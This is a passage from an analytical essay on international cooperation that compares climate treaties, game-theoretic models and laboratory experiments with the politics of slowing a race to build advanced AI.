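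The best evidence on protest comes from an unrelated cause, the conservative Tea Party movement. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the rallies it held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places, which created a natural experiment because rain falls regardless of politics. Places that stayed dry had larger rallies and cast more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Each extra protester produced more than one extra vote, so attending a rally had more effect than voting alone.

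Disruptive climate protests may also help by increasing support for moderate groups. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a major motorway in 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation. This is weaker evidence than the rainfall study because a survey cannot show whether the protest changed any policy.

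### Who can influence the development of AI

Someone who stops using AI has less reason to expect a useful effect than a driver who stays at home. Each tonne of CO2 adds about the same amount of warming, but there is no comparable figure for how much an AI subscription changes the chance of a catastrophe. The company might spend the subscription fee on faster chips or on safety research. A customer who cancels might also switch to a less careful developer.

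On the other hand, far fewer people make the important decisions about AI, so an employee or official who changes one of them could have an enormous effect. Suppose a researcher has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing about a safety measure that lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80 lives on average, compared with the 0.14–0.29 deaths that Bressler attributes to an average American's lifetime emissions. But there is little evidence for either number in the researcher's case. Bressler could use records of temperatures and deaths, but no similar records exist for AI. The measure might also do more harm than good.

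In the researchers' version of the inefficacy objection, if one researcher refuses to build a dangerous system, somebody else will. A company with many good applicants can absorb a resignation much as Richard absorbs a lost sale. The argument is weaker for people with rare skills and for large groups who leave together. It also doesn't count against staying and objecting. Someone who resigns may give up a place in the meetings where colleagues decide whether a model is safe.

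The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* spoke out together. Their statement made it harder to dismiss worries about automated AI research as the fears of outsiders. But it did not commit the signatories to stopping work, and Amodei gives other reasons for now wanting to slow down.

Public statements by outsiders have had less visible effect on the companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, but the leading developers continued their work.

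In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Supporters of a ban can now ask their representatives to back a specific bill, though it will restrict nobody unless it becomes law.

Campaigners have found it easier to block a law than to pass one. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after state officials, child-safety groups and others campaigned against it. The vote preserved the states' power to regulate AI but did not make any AI system safer. It is good evidence that organised pressure can work, at least when people with very different worries join together. It is weaker evidence that the same coalition would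 support a halt to frontier development, which many of its members never asked for.

A lawsuit can go ahead without majority support. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Filing the suit did not halt any development. A single judge could in principle order a halt, although the companies would certainly appeal. Another difficulty is that California generally lets private parties sue under its unfair competition law only if they have already lost money or property, and the harm the plaintiffs most want to prevent has not happened yet.

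All these routes are much more open to some people than to others. A tonne of emissions cut by a driver in Nairobi counts as much as one cut by a driver in Chicago, but the driver in Nairobi has no vote in the United States and no say in China, the countries with the leading AI developers. Even Americans who don't work for the companies have to judge the danger without much of the evidence, such as the findings that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. They can still press for laws requiring companies to publish more.

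## Why states cooperate or fail to: theory and experiments

A government deciding whether to cut emissions faces a choice like the Sunday driver's. Its own country pays for the cuts, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Beeson's third premise is that states do not cooperate at the speed and scale that global dangers demand. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when this is likely to be true.

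### Three games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 4 units and gives each of two countries a benefit of 3. The table lists country A's payoff first:

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A does not cut | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

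The theory predicts that neither country will cut emissions. But if the cost of cutting falls from 4 to 2, each country gains by cutting even if the other does nothing, so the dilemma disappears. Cheap solar power has had this effect for part of the electricity supply.

Repetition can also help. If the two countries face the same choice every year, each can threaten to stop cutting emissions for good once the other cheats. Let *δ* be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Cooperating forever is worth 2/(1 − *δ*), while cheating brings 3 this year and nothing afterwards, so neither gains by cheating if *δ* is at least 1/3. With many countries the threat is less believable because, as Nordhaus (2015) points out in *Climate Clubs*, such punishments also hurt the countries that carry them out.

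In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so:

| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two stable outcomes here are that both hold back or that both continue. Which one happens depends on trust. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

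A threshold public good is something that everyone enjoys, but only if total contributions reach a target. In one laboratory version, six players have €40 each. Unless they give €120 between them, each has a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever money is left. The table shows what a player keeps on average:

| Total given by the other five | If the player gives €20 | If the player gives nothing |
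|---|---|---|
| €60 | €2 | €4 |
| €100 | €20 | €4 |
| €120 | €20 | €40 |

A player gains by giving only when the contribution determines whether the group reaches the target. If everyone gives €20, nobody gains by giving less, but if nobody else gives, one player's €20 is wasted. The theory therefore predicts that groups will either just reach the target or give nothing.

### Why climate agreements tend to be small or shallow

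No world government can force states to keep their promises, so a climate treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member gains by joining and obeying. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) studied such treaties with two models. Both indicated that these treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource. A treaty can keep many members only if full cooperation would achieve little more than countries would by acting separately.

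A simple example shows why. Each unit of emissions cut is worth 1 to every country, and a country that cuts *q* units pays *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. If *m* countries sign a treaty that maximises their joint gain, each cuts *m* units, because it now counts the benefit to all the members. When one member leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit and the others reduce their cuts to *m* − 1 units each. The leaver loses 2*m* − 2 in benefits and saves (*m*² − 1)/2 in costs:

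| Members | Benefit lost by leaving | Cost saved by leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Stays |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Breaks even |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 | Leaves |
| 10 | 18 | 49.5 | Leaves |

No treaty of this kind is stable with more than three members, however many countries there are. In a world of ten, each country gets a payoff of 9.5 if all act alone and 50 if all cooperate. A treaty of three gives each member 11.5 and each outsider 15.5. The more countries there are, the more they would gain from full cooperation and the smaller the share of that gain a stable treaty can deliver. Negotiators can attract more members with a shallower treaty, which asks less of each.

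Nordhaus gets a similar result when countries can form several separate coalitions. If there are ten identical countries, they split into five pairs, and the average carbon price (the charge for emitting a tonne of CO2) is a fifth of the level that would be best for the world. Without treaties, it would be a tenth. Using countries' actual sizes, he estimates that the price without cooperation would be about 12 per cent of the best level.

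### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposes changing the payoffs with a climate club, whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A tariff based on the carbon in each product would have less effect, since much of a country's pollution comes from things it doesn't export, such as electricity.

He illustrates this with the United States, on the assumptions that the other rich countries have joined, the carbon price is $25 a tonne and the figures are in billions of dollars a year:

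| Tariff on outsiders | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

In his model of 15 regions, none joins the club without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3 per cent tariff is enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 per cent tariff achieves nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff does not bring in every region, because many would rather pay it than make such expensive cuts. Yet in the model a price of $50 reduces emissions by only 36 per cent, while $100 reduces them by 72 per cent. The club is therefore better suited to strengthening weak climate policy than to reaching net zero. However, the model is based on 2011, and clean energy has become much cheaper since then, so the same carbon price should now reduce emissions more.

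The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate with their own tariffs. Nordhaus would amend trade law to forbid retaliation, but a country that refuses to join the club might ignore that law too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance but warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He would split the problem into separate, linked agreements, for example on individual gases.

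### Free-riding or domestic conflict

All these models treat a country as a single decision-maker. In their 2020 article "Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma", the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within countries between groups that would gain from such policy and groups that would lose. They reason that if free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would match one another's policies and do little without a treaty to restrain free-riders. Their review of what governments have done supports neither prediction.

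Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, argue that standard models of collective action do not make those predictions, so the test provides no evidence about free-riding. The example with ten countries supports their point, since each country cuts 1 unit without a treaty, whatever the others do. Aklin and Mildenberger stood by their view in their response, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023).

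The reply weakens the test, but it does not show that free-riding explains much. The United States passed a climate law in 2022 and restricted clean-energy tax credits in 2025. Its share of the damage from climate change hardly changed in between, so free-riding cannot easily explain the reversal, but the change in the party in power can. Free-riding is better at explaining why even willing governments do less than would be best for the world.

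Negotiators who follow game theory would make conditional offers, such as a promise to cut emissions more if other countries do. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, such an offer will achieve little unless it also strengthens the groups in those countries that would gain from climate policy.

### Laboratory games

Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised the €120 game and published the results in 2008. Thirty groups of six students played ten rounds, and each player could give €0, €2 or €4 per round. The researchers varied the chance that players would lose their remaining money if the group missed its target. A player who gave a fair share in a successful group kept €20.

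| Chance of loss if the group fails | Average kept by a player who gives nothing and whose group fails | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Players gave much more when failure was likely to ruin them, as the theory predicts. But half the groups failed even when success would have left everybody far better off.

Better communication can prevent many of these failures. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither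 was binding.

When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups reached it. The other two failed because one person in each group bought far fewer chips than promised. All 10 groups reached the threshold when they knew what it was but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20.

In another 20 groups, a computerised spinning wheel chose a threshold between 100 and 200 chips after the groups had bought their chips. Cooperation collapsed, with 16 groups buying too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss and the other four having at most a 20 per cent chance. Where only the threshold was uncertain, groups on average proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged about 158 and bought 77. Barrett and Dannenberg compare this to climate talks, in which governments set a goal, pledge less than it requires and may deliver less than they pledge.

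Cooperation collapses because a chip costs its buyer more than it returns to them. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip's ordinary benefit brings the total to €0.20. The group as a whole gains €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the buyer gains only €0.20. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns a game in which everyone wants to reach it into a prisoner's dilemma.

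A narrower range makes each chip more valuable to its buyer. On these figures, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*:

| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of a chip that costs €1 | Groups that avoided the loss |
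|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Scientists know climate thresholds far less precisely than this. Estimates of the threshold for the West Antarctic ice sheet, for example, range from 1 to 3°C. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) found that fear of an uncertain threshold still made players contribute more than they did in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but not enough to prevent the catastrophe.

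Warning signs might narrow the range of possible thresholds as a tipping point approaches. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested the effect of this on giving, with 240 people in groups of six. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90 per cent of groups gave that much. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, 30 per cent did. Some groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed to between $108 and $132. Of these, 70 per cent gave at least $120, but only 20 per cent gave the $132 that guaranteed safety. With just ten groups in each condition, the rise from 30 to 70 per cent could be due to chance, although the increase in the amount given after the warning probably was not.

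### How far students can stand in for states

The players in these games are often students, who stand to lose a few euros if they misjudge. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 studies of climate games in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* and found that 92 used only students. Just 21 included people with a particular connection to the subject, such as policy-makers or workers in affected industries.

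How the games are designed may matter more than who plays them. In most games, people give money to a common fund, whereas climate policy often requires people to stop doing something profitable. Players also usually start with no history, while governments have been breaking promises for decades. Martin and colleagues also cite two studies suggesting that people's cooperation in such games does not predict well how much they will pay to reduce real emissions.

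Leaders might also reason differently from students. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared the results of experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Guntermann and Lenz report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that the two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons. This is somewhat reassuring, but an experiment with few politicians can easily miss a real difference.

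Leaders also act for other people, which seems to make them tougher. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three, each with one representative who spent the country's money. In the first game, 33 per cent of these groups reached the target, compared with 60 per cent of groups in which six people played for themselves. The researchers had picked the first representatives at random, so the role itself probably caused the difference. Voters then tended to re-elect representatives who had given less than their fair share.

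The outcome was better than this suggests, because by the third game the generous representatives were making up for the selfish ones in 10 of 15 groups, up from 4 in the first. Everyone gained, but the selfish countries gained most. Countries get no practice rounds with the real climate, so the results from the first game may be more relevant.

The games are therefore weak evidence about how often states will succeed, since the success rate depends on stakes and rules the researchers chose. They are better evidence about what helps or hinders cooperation. In several experiments, uncertainty about a threshold seriously harmed cooperation, and the reason does not depend on the players being students.

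### A race to build AI

In *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

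Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. It will do so if this is better than letting the leader win:

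*s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*)

This is true whenever *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose is therefore *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, and at 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

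More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and enmity is complete, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Knowledge of the teams' skill also increases the danger, because a team that can see a close rival has a stronger reason to cut corners. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50 per cent instead of 67.

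Amodei's position resembles the model's answer for complete enmity (*e* = 1), in which the leader spends exactly its lead on safety. He argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei claims more about the danger of a Chinese lead than he has shown. A country might lead in chatbots and lag in robotics or drone production, and a small advantage in one of these areas would not amount to military domination. In the model's terms, Bauschard questions whether enmity should be so high.

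In the model, a larger lead is safer, but that may not be true for states. Bauschard cites a 2025 report warning that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The model also does not include agreements. Teams that can negotiate may need to know about one another's work to check that everyone is keeping their promises, so the model's result about knowledge is a poor argument for secrecy.

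### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Whether states can agree to stop racing depends on what their leaders expect the winner to get. In the next table, a country gets 10 points for winning, 0 for losing to its rival and 6 if both hold back. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning. If either country races, it may cause an AI catastrophe, which takes 20 points from each.

| What the two countries do | Country's payoff if racing carries no risk of catastrophe | Country's payoff if the risk is 20% |
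|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 10 | 4 |
| Both race | 5 | 0 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | −4 |

Leaders who see no risk of catastrophe are in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does. At a risk of 20 per cent, the same choice becomes an assurance game, in which a country prefers to hold back if its rival does but still races if its rival races. With these payoffs, the game changes when the risk passes about 13 per cent.

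A country that fears the risk more also needs to trust its rival less. If it puts the risk at 20 per cent, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 67 per cent likely to do the same. If it puts the risk at 50 per cent, a 19 per cent chance is enough.

Cooperation requires both governments to see the danger. If one thinks racing is safe, it will race, and the other will race too, even if it is frightened. Experts disagree too much about the risk for either government to assume that the other shares its view. Bauschard points out a related inconsistency in Amodei, who warns that AI could escape human control but, when he discusses China, assumes that whichever state builds it will control it. A leader who took the warning seriously would value winning the race less.

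Uncertainty about the threshold is a problem here too. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control, so each new model adds a little to the risk and may bring its developer a large profit. A government could therefore approve every step of the race even if it feared the outcome. OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity, or a cap on computing power, would set a definite limit. But Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators are restrained by a threshold only if they believe it is based on science rather than politics. People who know that nothing terrible happens at the exact limit may be tempted to go slightly past it.

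### How the AI race compares with climate change

Having fewer parties makes cooperation easier on AI than on climate change. In the example based on Barrett's theory, a self-enforcing agreement can have two or three members, which is far too few for climate change but might be enough for frontier AI as long as only the United States and China are in the lead.

States have less to gain from defecting on climate change than on AI, which makes climate cooperation easier. In Nordhaus's example, the United States gains about $8 billion a year by staying out of a club that has no tariffs, a tiny amount for an economy of its size. A country that broke an AI agreement might hope for a permanent military advantage. It might also expect to escape punishment, because a threat to stop cooperating next year won't deter a state that expects to have won by then. Although the AI race has fewer players than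 climate policy, it may have only one round instead of many.

Cheating on emissions is fairly easy to detect, since coal plants and oil imports are hard to hide. Detecting it a few years late also does limited harm. Large AI data centres are conspicuous too, because they need so much electricity. Research that makes training more efficient is much harder to spot, since it can look like ordinary programming.

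Detection also has to come in time. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project needs a year to succeed, they have a 93 per cent chance of finding it first. If faster research cuts the time needed to three months, the chance falls to 49 per cent.

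## The record of international agreements on climate, ozone, weapons and AI

Laboratory games show what helps or hinders cooperation, but only the historical record shows how often states cooperate. Most treaties fit Beeson's third premise, that states cooperate too little and too slowly. The clearest exception is the agreement that protects the ozone layer.

### How often treaties achieve their aims

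In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of research on what treaties achieve. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of agreements among more than two countries. Only 82 gave enough detail for a combined statistical analysis. It covered 53 treaties, as Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

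The studies measured very different things, such as trade and child labour, so the reviewers converted each result to a common scale:

*Z* = estimated effect / standard error

The standard error is the typical size of an error due to chance, and a *Z* above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. A treaty that cut pollution by 4 per cent, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, would have a *Z* of 4. One that cut it by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 15 points, would have a *Z* of only 1.3. A high *Z* therefore means that an effect is clear in the data, but not necessarily that it is large.

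Trade and finance treaties consistently did what their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Some results were perverse. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

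Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature that seemed to help treaties succeed. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. Treaties also seemed to do better when fewer countries negotiated them, perhaps because a large group has to weaken the text until everyone accepts it.

The review probably understates the effect of the most successful treaties. Researchers often measure a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, which is impossible once every country has joined. Treaties also look less effective than they are because governments tend to write them about hard problems, and more effective because countries that would have complied anyway are more likely to join. The review left out agreements between two countries, so it has no evidence on the American–Soviet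 arms treaties, the closest precedents for a deal on AI between the United States and China. It gives good reason to expect little from a typical global treaty without penalties, but it is a poor guide to what two rivals could agree on.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and cataracts. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later.

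Jehn (2026) points out that ozone loss is invisible and its damage builds up slowly, which usually makes cooperation difficult. Scientists pushed for action first, and campaign groups and UNEP took over much of the work as the evidence grew. Canada, Norway, Sweden and a few other countries led by example.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol needed only a few countries to make a large difference. The first 46 to join included all the major producers of CFCs, among them the United States, France, Germany and Japan, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. The protocol took effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no government had to worry about acting almost alone.

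The United States had good reason to act in any case. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost, if no other country had made the cuts, so the protocol's most important member did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

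Substitutes for most uses were not ready in 1987. DuPont had cut back its research in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. The protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but that was enough to guarantee a market for alternatives. Chemical companies developed new coolants, and electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or stop cleaning them. As substitutes appeared, governments tightened the schedule, and rich countries stopped producing CFCs for nearly all uses by 1996.

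The Montreal Protocol's trade measures discouraged free-riding. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Each new member made it more expensive to stay out, because outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell. The threat was also credible, because a country that was already giving up CFCs lost little by refusing to import them, whereas a broad tariff hurts the country that imposes it.

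Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid the additional cost of switching. China and India joined only after rich countries had agreed to create the fund. It has since spent more than $4 billion, less than the world now invests in climate measures in a day.

Cheating is possible, but atmospheric measurements can detect it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years although countries reported almost no production. Scientists used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

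The protocol has halted 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Many ozone-depleting chemicals are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the protocol has slowed global warming. In 2016 its members agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not harm ozone but do warm the planet. Full compliance with that agreement could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

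### What Kyoto and Paris did differently

Negotiators took Montreal as a model for the climate treaties, as Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) recounts, but they left out most of what had made it effective:

| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must make cuts | Everyone, with extra time for poorer countries | Industrialised countries | Everyone, but each country sets its own target |
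| Trade measures against outsiders | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty for missing a target | Possible loss of members' trading rights | Larger cuts in the next period | None |
| Role of the United States | Early leader | Never ratified | Left twice |

The Kyoto Protocol set 37 industrialised countries an average target of 5 per cent below 1990 emissions in 2008–2012. China, the largest emitter by then, had no target. A country that missed its target by 100 million tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 million tonnes in the next period. But it could bargain for an easier target in that period, or leave the treaty. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving and faced no penalty.

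All the countries that stayed in the protocol met their targets, though some did so by buying credits from others. This is only limited evidence that the protocol reduced emissions. Emissions in the former communist countries fell when their industry collapsed in the early 1990s, before the protocol existed. Many of the other members were rich democracies that would probably have cut their emissions anyway.

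The United States also had much less to gain from Kyoto than from Montreal. Sunstein cites an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the country $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Such estimates help explain why the United States kept supporting Montreal but never supported Kyoto, though cheap solar power and batteries have since made them a poor guide to current costs.

The Paris Agreement brought in nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. Governments report their progress and are supposed to set a stronger target every five years, but the committee that reviews compliance cannot punish them. The second American withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes. Poirier and Hoffman's findings suggest that reporting without enforcement will achieve little. Projected warming has nevertheless fallen since 2015.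 The agreement may be partly responsible, because voters, courts and investors can hold a government to a published target, but nobody has separated the agreement's effect from that of cheaper technology.

The European Union has come closest to adding a trade measure. Since January 2026 it has charged importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for the carbon emitted in making them, and it deducts any carbon price already paid abroad. This gives other countries a reason to tax carbon themselves and keep the revenue. But the charge covers a small part of their emissions, and many developing countries see it as protectionism.

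### The collapse at COP31

The UN's annual climate conferences decide by consensus because governments have never agreed on a voting rule. If each of the 198 parties had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, the text would pass only 14 per cent of the time. In practice, countries negotiate in groups, and a chair can sometimes overrule a lone objector, as one did with Bolivia in 2010, but cannot overrule a large bloc.

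At COP30, held in Brazil in November 2025, governments adopted a voluntary plan to curb fossil fuels and a goal of tripling finance for adaptation to the effects of warming (Carbon Brief, *COP30*, 2025). Oil-producing states blocked a formal roadmap for ending fossil-fuel use. Brazil said it would pursue one outside the talks, according to the World Resources Institute.

A year later, in Antalya, Turkey, governments could not agree on any overall text. Turkey and Australia, which jointly led COP31, proposed an "Antalya pact" that did not clearly mention curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, and was the longest in the talks' history. Negotiators had also argued about climate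 science, according to AFP's *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026).

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out unless the pact mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests. According to them, many developing countries were willing to accept the pact even though it was weak on finance and left out what they wanted on trade measures such as the EU's carbon charge. These countries thought the pact already favoured the EU's priorities and could not accept the further demand.

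The accounts agree that the EU refused the text, so the dispute is mainly about whether it should have. The EU had a case, since governments had agreed at COP28 in 2023 to transition away from fossil fuels, and a pact that left this out could have looked like a retreat. But poorer countries had reason to resist new demands while a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation finance remained undecided. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) describes widening rifts over equity and historic responsibility as well as fuels and money. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had faced a similar dispute and settled it with a fund, but replacing CFCs was far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels.

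Governments adopted many separate decisions, covering a mechanism to help workers and communities through the move to clean energy, support for countries struck by climate disasters, and technology. Carbon Brief describes several of these decisions as limited or procedural. Chatterjee and Kung list the programme on cutting emissions and guidance on what national targets should contain among the items that failed. Both were among the items most directly related to the cause of warming. A proposal about how the conference makes decisions also failed. All three will return automatically at the next conference.

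The collapse probably added little CO2 directly, since a pact with no clear commitment on fossil fuels would not have closed many coal plants. It may have done more damage to the negotiating process. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, expressed "deep disappointment" and spoke of reform.

More happened outside the negotiations. Growing coalitions of countries support roadmaps for moving away from fossil fuels, and about 80 countries endorsed a global target of getting 35 per cent of final energy from electricity by 2035. Electricity's share is now about a fifth, so it would have to rise by more than 1.5 percentage points a year to meet the target.

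Poirier found that small groups do better, which is somewhat encouraging for these coalitions, but he suggests that members of small groups may simply be like-minded from the start. Major producers also helped lead the Montreal Protocol from the beginning, while the three largest oil producers, the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia, are not leading these coalitions. Willing countries can still help by buying enough clean technology to make it cheaper for everyone else.

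### What arms control shows about verification

A government may refuse even an agreement it would like to keep if it fears its rival will cheat. Verification (checking whether members comply) can remove this fear if it catches cheating early enough for the government to respond.

Nuclear weapons are relatively easy to verify because they need rare materials and large facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and tries to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month. Inspectors add up what a plant should contain and compare it with what they find:

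missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The method is weakest at the largest plants. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent could mask the loss of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and unannounced visits.

Such checks can miss secret programmes, and detecting a violation does not guarantee that other states will stop it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the declared facilities they had been visiting. The checks worked in North Korea, where the IAEA found evidence in 1992 that the country had made more plutonium than it had admitted. But other states could not agree on a response strong enough to stop it. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb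 in 2006.

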